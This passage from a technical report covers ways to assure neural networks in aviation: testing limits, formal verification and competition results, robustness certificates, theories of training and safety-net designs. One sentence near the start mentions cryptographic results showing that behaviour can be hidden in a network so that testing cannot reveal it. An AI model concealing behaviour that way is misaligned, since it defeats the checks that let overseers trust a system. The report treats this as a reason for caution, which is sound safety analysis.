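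Faults this rare would not matter for the runway network, whose requirement allows one error in 10,000, but they would for a function that must never fail or a system where an adversary can search for the bad inputs. The theorem also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that counterexamples from a trusted verifier, or access to a model's intermediate computations, might avoid the difficulty. Cryptographic results show that someone can hide behaviour in a network so that no practical amount of testing would reveal it, which is another reason for caution about relying on testing alone.

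## Formal verification and robustness certificates

Formal verification proves mathematically that a given model meets a specification for every input in a stated set, so it can rule out rare faults that tests tend to miss. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof using the model's weights. For camera images, though, a proof usually covers only a tiny set of inputs.

### How a verifier works

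Most verifiers can handle networks made of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The developer supplies the network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) frames verification as a search for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the property. If no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in the set.

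A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose it turns an aircraft's sideways offset x, in metres, into a steering correction y, in degrees:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.2 when x is between −2 and 2. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Work out the range of each quantity separately. h₁ is between 0 and 2, and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. That is above 1.2, so the property is still undecided. The estimate is loose because h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and then h₂ is 1, not 0.
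2. Replace each ReLU with straight-line limits that depend on x. If a ReLU's input s is between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l), and it is never below 0 or below s. This gives h₁ ≤ x/2 + 1 and h₂ ≥ x − 1, so y is at most x/2 + 1 and also at most 2 − x/2. The two limits meet at x = 1, where both are 1.5. The property is still undecided.
3. Split the problem according to whether the first ReLU is off or on. If it is off, x is at most 0, both ReLUs output zero, and y = 0. If it is on, h₁ is exactly x, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

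The correction is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. If the permitted maximum had been 0.9 degrees, the verifier could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample, since y is 1 there.

### Why exact verification is hard

Every ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by using bounds to settle whole groups at once, and a good choice of which ReLU to split next helps considerably. Davis (2026) obtained consistent speedups in two verifiers by looking ahead at the effects of a split before making it.

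No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that counterexamples are easy to check but finding one is as hard as a large family of search problems that includes 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

A network can encode a 3-SAT problem by representing true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each clause gets a neuron of this kind, and the network outputs 1 minus their sum. Further neurons can rule out input values between 0 and 1. The output can then reach 1 only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

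NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. An annual verification competition includes 100 random 3-SAT instances, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as neural network verification problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all of them.

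A developer can also avoid the explosion by stopping after step 2. Such a *relaxation* is fast and still sound but incomplete, meaning it may return "unknown" for a true property, as it did for the steering network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard early test for verifiers came from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Another forbids that advisory when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

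In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked the properties with a verifier called Reluplex. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools completed them all. The task is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example for a commercial toolbox.

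The tools proved 139 of the checks and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total. An applicant would have to fix the networks, show that the violated property was stricter than safety requires, or protect the aircraft in some other way.

### What the competition shows

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost and counts a check as solved if the tool returns a correct proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines steps 2 and 3 above on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 checks in the main track, or 95%. The table gives its results on eight of the benchmarks, some from a secondary track.

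| Network | Weights | What the property allows to vary | Time limit per check | Proofs | Counterexamples | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Positions and movements of two aircraft | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of a sentence | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 1,080 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Sensor readings | Under 6 min on average | 39 | 23 | 62 |
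| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | Small changes to pixels | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to pixels | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | At most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by up to 15 brightness levels | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 45 |

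The overall figure of 95% falls to 92% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for 40% of the main track. Only 1,493 of the solved checks were proofs. However, the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks leave out the easiest cases, so a random sample of images would probably give better results.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every check on VGG-16 but only 62.5% of those on vision transformers with about 1/2,000 as many weights. Some of the VGG-16 checks vary only one pixel, so most ReLUs probably can't switch between active and inactive. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLUs are.

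The runway network would be among the harder ones to verify because camera images have so many pixels. One benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, the most of any in 2025. The two tools that attempted its six checks found a counterexample to every one, so neither proved that a property holds for a network with that many inputs.

The competition grew in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 checks on 467 networks in the main track, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The track now includes VGG-16, the vision transformers and a simplified object detector. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write the program.

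The 2026 competition also introduced a format that can describe properties of several networks at once. This could help with EASA's requirement to verify that conversion for flight hardware has not harmed a network, because a developer could state that the original and the converted network must give nearly the same output.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size, because the method only runs the network and never analyses its weights. It replaces the network with a *smoothed classifier*, which gives whatever answer the network gives most often when someone adds random noise to the image. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer under this noise. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every image within the radius

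radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst possible network for a given p, which is one whose answer switches across a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This probability stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), and for any other network with the same p it stays above one half for at least that distance.

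The developer has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose the network gives the same answer to 100,000 noisy copies of a runway photograph. Then p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation as for an error-free test. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 samples can support at that confidence. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples for each photograph.

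For a greyscale photograph with a million pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1, the radius is 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This covers turning any three black pixels white, a distance of about 1.7, but not brightening the whole photograph by one of the camera's 255 steps, because a million tiny changes add up to a distance of 3.9.

A confidence of 99.9% is also too low for the runway network, because it allows up to one certificate in 1,000 to be false, which is ten times the permitted error rate. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times on each picture.

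### Lipschitz networks and the cost in accuracy

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L times r. Suppose the gap between a network's scores for "runway" and "no runway" has Lipschitz constant L and equals m for a particular photograph. Then changing the photograph by a distance smaller than m/L can't change the network's answer.

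Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, but 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give about a million, which makes the radius uselessly small. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this by holding every layer to a constant of 1 throughout training. The gap between two scores then has a constant of at most √2, so a gap of 1 guarantees a radius of 0.7. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling. However, the constraint limits how sharply the network can react to small but important details, which tends to reduce its ordinary accuracy.

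Researchers compare these methods by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a stated radius. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used randomised smoothing to reach 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with a second network before classifying. In the 2019 work, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 gave larger radii but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

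The 2025 competition gives more recent evidence of the same conflict. Its vision transformers, trained to resist small changes to the input, classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while good conventional networks exceed 95%. Part of the difference comes from the transformers' small size, which makes them easier to verify. The three traffic-sign networks classify between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of 45 checks.

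The runway requirement allows one error in 10,000, so giving up even 1% of ordinary accuracy to obtain a certificate would raise the network's error rate to at least 100 times the limit.

### Properties that nobody can write down

No formula describes every image that contains a runway, so most proofs about images cover sets such as "every image within a small distance of this photograph". Zhao notes that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model (a description of the changes an attacker can make) that does not cover natural distribution shift.

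Sensor readings are easier to describe. In the benchmark on aircraft parts, an engineer can require the predicted remaining life to stay within a set range for given sensor readings, or to change in the right direction as a reading worsens. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 checks in the benchmark.

Putting an image-generating network in front of the network that reads the images lets a verifier check properties stated in terms of physical positions. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the first network generates a camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, and a steering network reads that image. The verifier treats the pair as one network with four inputs. Six tools solved all 60 checks, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The developer of a vision system for runway approaches could do the same with distance, height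 and haze. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so the developer would need separate evidence that real approaches look like them.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, calculates how a picture of a room changes as the camera moves, rather than using a learned generator. The best tools settled nearly all the checks, but the camera movements were very small. Kaulen and colleagues give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about a seventh of a microsecond.

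### From one image to many

A local proof that small alterations don't change a network's answer can be extended to every possible image only if the network always gives the same answer, because a series of small alterations can connect any image to any other. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only images that the network classifies with high confidence. It reports that exact methods for proving even this weaker property are limited to networks with a few hundred weights.

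When a network takes only a few physical quantities as input, a verifier can sometimes cover their full range. The competition's *cersyve* benchmark tests whether small control networks are safe in every state within stated limits, where each state is described by two to six numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN resolved all 12 checks, six of them with proofs.

For images, the developer can combine verification with sampling. Suppose a verifier examines each of the 30,000 held-out images and proves that the runway network gives the right answer everywhere within a chosen radius. By the binomial bound, at most one new image in 10,000 would lack this property, with 95% confidence. This is a stronger result than an ordinary error-free test on the same images would provide. At 100 seconds per image, the work would take one computer about 35 days.

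However, every image without a proof must count as a failure, including those where the verifier ran out of time. On TinyImageNet, the best tool produced proofs for 137 of 200 checks. At that success rate, the upper bound on the failure rate would exceed 31%, so the method needs a network that is almost always easy to verify.

Blohm and colleagues extend the idea so that the developer doesn't have to choose the radius in advance. For each sampled image they record two numbers, the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. Write κ for a confidence threshold and ρ for a radius. If no sampled image has confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, their theorem gives

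P( distance < ρ | confidence ≥ κ ) < ε / p_min

Here p_min is a lower bound on the share of images that reach the threshold, and ε depends on the size of the sample. The statement holds for all suitable pairs of κ and ρ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof treats the images as points in a plane, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or weights. However, because the statement covers every pair at once, the formula requires a large sample, well over half a million images for ε of one in 10,000 and 95% confidence.

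The theorem also requires a reliable way to measure the distance. An exact verifier measures it reliably but slowly. Blohm and colleagues also allow an attack program that searches for a nearby image with a different answer, which is much faster but may miss the nearest one. The theorem would then guarantee only that this program rarely succeeds. If the images in service come from a different distribution than the sample, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how different the two are. A difference of 1% in the probability of failure would be a hundred times the whole runway allowance.

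Some verifiers use sampling. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for larger networks that is based on conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. In the 200 CIFAR-100 checks of 2025, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 checks. NNV still came first on that benchmark under the main scoring rule. A safety case should therefore state whether a "verified" result is a proof or an estimate.

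### Rounding and hardware

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network and image. A guarantee proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as installed. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker could exploit these rounding errors to find misclassified images inside regions that a verifier had declared safe.

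The same problem affected the competition's scoring. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that allowed a discrepancy of a millionth. With the tolerance, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, which came fourth.

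A tolerance also changes the property slightly, so two contradictory answers can both be correct. One tool may have proved the original property while another found an input that violates only the relaxed version. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed one software environment for checking counterexamples and required the input to lie exactly within the stated set. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that these rules make the scoring repeatable but don't settle which answer is right on other hardware.

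A developer can often deal with rounding by leaving a margin. The steering correction is at most 1 and the limit is 1.2, so rounding errors of a few millionths can't push it over the limit. This argument requires a proved bound on the flight computer's rounding error. DO-333 would require that bound anyway, as part of justifying the proof's assumptions. Some tools handle part of the rounding problem. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

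### Bugs in verifiers and proofs that others can check

The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark called SoundnessBench to expose bugs in verifiers. Every network in it has a hard-to-find violation of the property being checked, so any claimed proof is false. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. The main scoring rule awarded points for these 30 false proofs. The organisers have since proposed scoring against known answers wherever they exist. Because the winning α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, an independent one would provide stronger evidence that the team's tool is sound.

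The competition's scoring also differs from what a certifier needs. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score whenever its guesses are right more than 94% of the time. For a certifier, one false proof about a flight system could outweigh all the correct ones.

More testing of verifiers would help, and so would running two independent tools on each property. A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the steering example, suppose that y exceeded 1.2 in the case where the first ReLU is on. Two inequalities would then hold:

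- x − h₂ > 1.2, because the property fails;
- h₂ − x ≥ −1, because h₂ is never below x − 1.

Adding them gives 0 > 0.2, which is impossible. The instruction "add these two inequalities" is a *Farkas certificate*, a list of multipliers that turns a set of inequalities into an obvious contradiction. When the first ReLU is off, both h₁ and h₂ are zero, so y > 1.2 becomes 0 > 1.2.

The complete proof consists of the list of cases and a certificate for each. A checker confirms that the cases cover everything, then checks each certificate by multiplying and adding fractions without rounding. An applicant might then need to qualify only the checker under DO-330, however complicated the verifier was. This would be particularly useful for a tool like vibecheck, because an AI system wrote its code and a reviewer may find it hard to learn why each part is there.

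Such proofs are not yet standard. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal for the competition. Gokavarapu proves that his design for a proof-producing verifier is sound but only outlines experiments to measure its performance. Difficult properties may need very many cases, and each case makes the proof longer. The checker also takes the inequalities it receives as given, so someone still has to confirm that they describe the installed network and that rounding on the flight computer fits within the slack.

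## Theories of how networks train

Testing and verification are used on a finished network. Researchers who study training try to predict how it will proceed and what network it will produce. If their predictions became reliable enough, a certifier could treat training as a well-understood manufacturing process and rely less on inspecting each network.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics*, because it describes how training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as physics describes how forces move objects. Researchers already know the equations of training and can record every weight at every step. What makes prediction hard is the number of interacting parts. The case for optimism comes from five bodies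 of work:

- simplified models that researchers can solve exactly, such as networks without their nonlinear steps;
- limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide or deep and the mathematics gets easier;
- simple empirical laws for overall quantities, such as the average loss;
- theories of *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights;
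- behaviour that very different networks share.

Shared behaviour would let one theory cover many products. It could also be a problem for system designers, because two networks with different designs may have learned the same things and may fail on the same images.

Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately and gives up rigorous limits on the worst case. The generalisation bounds described earlier, by contrast, always hold under their assumptions but are often too loose to be useful. A prediction from learning mechanics might be within a few per cent of the truth, but nothing guarantees that it is. A certifier would have to treat the theory as a well-tested engineering model, trustworthy only in conditions like those in which it was tested.

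### Infinitely wide networks

Each training step adjusts the weights to improve the answers on the training images, which also changes the network's output f for every other image. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe these changes with a function that compares two images, x and x′:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ), summed over all weights θ

This *neural tangent kernel* is large when the same weight adjustments would push both outputs in the same direction. If training reduces the squared error on n images in very small steps, the output for any image x changes at the rate

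df(x)/dt = (1/n) Σ K(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), summed over the training images

In an ordinary network, K changes during training, which makes the equation very hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinite width. The training error then splits into components that each shrink as e^(−st), each with its own speed s. By time 5, a component with speed 1 is below 1% of its original size, while one with speed 0.01 is still at 95%. Stopping early leaves the slow components mostly unlearned, which can help if they are mainly noise.

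The theorem assumes a fully connected network, random starting weights on a particular scale, a smooth activation function and a finite training time. It doesn't establish how close a network of width 1,000 is to the infinite-width limit.

With a constant K, the outcome of training is essentially *kernel regression*, an older method that predicts from weighted comparisons with the training examples. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) forecast how kernel regression's test error would fall with more data on three collections of real images. They needed only the covariance of the image data and a description of the function to be learned. Their forecasting method usually fails if any of three conditions does not hold. One is that the data are roughly normally distributed, which is closer to true of complicated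 photographs than of simple handwritten digits.

Most practical networks do not behave like kernel regression with a constant K, because they learn features, meaning that their internal representations adapt to the data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) identifies this as the theory's main conceptual limit, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy a fixed kernel can lose. A network predicting a property of materials had an error of 2.11 kelvin on one measure. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the kernel computed after training and 21.7 kelvin with the kernel computed before it. The theory's limits are not entirely settled, since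 *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) challenges the usual conclusions about very wide and very deep networks.

If a network did train with a nearly constant K, a certifier could prove that training converges, under a further condition on K, and could estimate how much repeated runs should differ because of their random starting weights. The runway network probably doesn't train this way, since it has to learn what runways look like. Even if it did, the theory would not identify the dangerous images. The formula could give the network's answer for any particular image, but a certifier can already get that answer by running the network.

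### Choosing settings on a small network

Whether a wide network learns features depends on how its weights scale with width. If the final layer's weights shrink as 1/√width, the other weights barely move during training and the neural tangent kernel K stays nearly constant. If they shrink as 1/width, the other weights must move much further to have the same effect on the output, and the network learns features even at infinite width.

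The *Maximal Update Parameterization* (μP) extends the 1/width approach to deep networks. It includes a rule for the learning rate η:

η = η₀ · width^c

The theory gives the exponent c, which depends on the layer and the training method, and the developer finds η₀ by experiment. For hidden layers trained with Adam, a popular method, c is −1, so if a learning rate of 0.001 works best at width 256, the developer would use 0.0000625 at width 4,096. Simon and colleagues show experiments on transformers in which the best setting stayed nearly the same across widths under μP but drifted under the standard scheme.

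The rule works only if both networks are wide enough. Its derivation assumes infinite width, so the derivation does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. Researchers have found that a few summary statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width grows, which may partly explain this.

A similar rule covers the *batch size*, the number of examples in each training step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. For methods like Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. A developer retraining a network on different hardware could use these rules to keep the new run close to the old one.

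These rules are probably the most useful results in this section for a certifier today, because they make training more repeatable. The developer of the runway network could explain why each setting has its value instead of reporting that it performed best in a search. They could also tune small networks on validation data, train one large network and use the 30,000 held-out images only once, which avoids the penalty for testing many candidates. The rules do not show that the large network is accurate, because a well-chosen learning rate works just as well for learning wrong labels.

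### Scaling laws

Within a family of similar networks, the average loss on new data tends to follow a power law:

L = a · X^(−b)

X is the amount of training data, the number of weights or the amount of computation, provided that the other two are not limiting the network's performance. The developer fits a and b to results from small networks. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend to larger networks.

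Suppose early prototypes of the runway network had misclassified 1% of test images after training on 10,000 images and 0.5% after training on 100,000. If the error rate follows a power law too, it halves with every tenfold increase in data. Reaching one error in 10,000 would then take about 44 billion images, so the developer would know early on to change the design.

Chance variation in the test results makes the forecast imprecise. On 30,000 test images, an error rate of 0.5% means 150 errors, and chance would typically change that number by about 12. If the real rate were 0.48%, the forecast would be 19 billion images, and if it were 0.52%, about 110 billion. More prototypes would narrow this range, but each extra factor of ten between the prototypes and the product widens it.

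Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining its causes. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent b for realistic data and networks, so there is no independent reason to expect the line to stay straight. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating software reliability, described earlier, applies here too.

A certifier could still use the law to judge whether planned performance is plausible, or to spot an abnormal result. If the finished network did ten times better than the law predicted, someone should check whether test images had leaked into the training data. But a held-out test of the finished network gives better evidence of its error rate than any forecast, and gives it with a stated confidence.

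### The edge of stability

Developers can also monitor a run while it is in progress. One quantity to watch is the *sharpness*, the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the loss near a minimum is hw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If η is 0.01 and h is 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weights overshoot but settle down. If h is 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5 and the weights fly apart. The boundary is at

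h = 2/η

or 200 in this example.

In experiments on small photographs with three kinds of network, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there, while the training loss continued to fall. Researchers call this unexpected behaviour the *edge of stability*. Because real loss functions are not exactly quadratic, growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Simon and colleagues report that calculations based on this mechanism closely match the path of the weights in experiments. It is still unclear why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

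The 2/η value applies to full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. Most developers use small batches and adaptive methods such as Adam, for which the theory is less complete.

Sharpness could reveal an abnormal training run. If sharpness levels off near 200 in nine runs with the same settings but stays at 20 in a tenth, the code or data may be faulty. A normal value is only weak reassurance, because a network trained without any images of fog could also level off at 200.

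### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures a model's complexity by how much of the space of possible weights gives close to the lowest possible loss, rather than simply by the number of weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and a smaller λ means a simpler model.

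Two models can have different learning coefficients even if each has two weights, a and b, between −1 and 1. In the first model, the excess loss is a² + b², so both weights must be close to zero for a good fit. In the second, it is a²b², so one weight can take any value in the range if the other is zero. The excess loss is below 0.0001 for about 0.008% of the possible weight pairs in the first model and 5.6% in the second. The learning coefficients are 1 and 1/2, respectively.

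In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks often have a smaller λ, because many combinations of weights produce the same function. For *Bayesian* learning, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit, the expected excess loss on new data is approximately

λ/n

when the number of examples n is large and the model can represent the truth. For a million images and an ordinary model with a million weights, this would be 0.5 nats if taken at face value, not much better than the 0.69 nats of a coin toss. With λ = 100 it would be 0.0001 nats. The theory therefore shows how a huge network could generalise well, but not that a particular one does.

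Commenters on the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* dispute how far this applies to real training. Critics object that developers use gradient descent, not Bayesian learning, and doubt that λ dominates the result at realistic values of n when the network has far more weights than it needs. A defender replies that such approximations are common and successful in physics and that experiments should decide, but agrees that the link to gradient descent still needs work.

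Developers can estimate a version of λ during training. A sudden change may mean that the network has switched to a different kind of solution, and if two training runs have very different values, their networks have probably learned different things. Either would be a good reason to investigate. The estimate doesn't show what the network learned, and one of the critics suspects that it may not measure the true λ.

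### Equal averages and unequal dangers

These theories mostly describe averages, which can hide rare failures just as test results can. Suppose two runway networks each misclassify one image in 10,000, exactly the permitted rate. One image in 100,000 shows a wet runway with the sun low behind it. The table gives the errors each network makes on 100 million images.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
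| Errors on the 1,000 images with low sun and a wet runway | 500 | 5 |
| Errors on all other images | 9,500 | 9,995 |
| Total errors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate with low sun and a wet runway | 50% | 0.5% |

Network A is a hundred times more dangerous in low sun, yet both networks would sit at the same point on a graph of average error against training data. If the developer repaired A to match B in low sun, A's total errors would fall only from 10,000 to 9,505. A forecast of total errors would have to be accurate to better than 5% for the hundredfold improvement to show. Both networks could also have used the same learning rate and levelled off at the same sharpness.

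A developer could fit a scaling law for low sun alone by measuring how the error rate in that condition falls as more low-sun images are added to the training set. But this requires low-sun test images, which the developer could use to test the finished network directly. The law would mainly help the developer decide how many more low-sun images to collect for training.

### Whether the theory can ground safety work

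Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a mature theory would identify the variables that matter. They also hope to support research into what the internal parts of a trained network do. Much of that research assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal values, and a theory of training could show when this is true.

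*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the Alignment Forum, finds stronger arguments that a theory of deep learning is possible than that it would be useful. It argues that the field has so far mostly explained known facts. It names μP as the notable exception, but says engineers could have found that rule by experiment or from a simple model. Its most serious point for certification is that learning mechanics does not try to discover what a particular network has learned, so it cannot serve as a rigorous auditing tool.

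The reviewer partly relented a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more of the work behind μP. That work now seemed to the reviewer to be a research tradition that had built on itself for years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still thought that a full explanation of why networks generalise was far from established, and agreed with a commenter that μP is not in itself relevant to safety.

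Other sceptics doubt that a theory is possible because decades of effort have not produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field is now much larger and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They answer the complaint that large language models are far too complicated by arguing that partial theories of learning rates or scaling are already useful. They accept that a theory of training also needs a theory of data. A commenter on *Quick paper review* argues that the field's weak connection to the most advanced models is evidence that the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer responds by asking why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

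It is also possible that nobody needs such a theory. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics existed, and a binomial bound from held-out images holds whether or not anyone understands training. Simon and colleagues instead cite the steam engine in favour of theory, because it led to a science with much wider uses. They add that if people are to oversee AI systems, they will need a theory that people can understand, even if AI does much of the research. In an earlier debate about rigour in the field, Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* made a more modest request for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let researchers share their insights without confusion, and the rules for learning rates come close to meeting that request.

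The claim that no theory is possible already looks too strong, given how well some of these predictions work. The worry about coarseness is harder to answer, because Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to trade detail for insight and expect it to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A rare failure on a wet runway could easily be one of these cases. For the next few years, a certifier can reasonably accept the theory as evidence that the developer controlled the training process, which EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm already covers. The claim that the network fails rarely enough in dangerous conditions needs other evidence, or a system that stays safe when the network is wrong.

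## System designs that limit reliance on the network

Engineers can sometimes design a system to stay safe however badly the network performs. The safety claim then depends on a simpler part, such as a stored table or a monitor with a conventional backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of one such design as limiting the network's authority rather than making the network verifiable. Someone must still define safe behaviour precisely enough to build the simpler part.

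### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A *safety net* combines a neural network with a list of the network's mistakes. It suits the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems because their designers already have an answer for every situation they consider. An optimisation program scores each possible advisory in each state of an encounter and saves the scores in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the ACAS Xu table cut down by a factor of about 180 needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. A network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The developer deals with those in four steps:

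1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the finished network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store the right advisory for each entry that the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, look for the current state among the stored entries. If it is there, use the stored advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

The system answers every entry correctly because either the network got it right in step 2 or the developer stored the right answer in step 3. Overfitting does no harm, because the system will never face an entry that the developer has not checked. The generalisation gap that EASA asks about is therefore zero. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of stored answers.

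In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reported results for two open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and VCAS gives vertical ones.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
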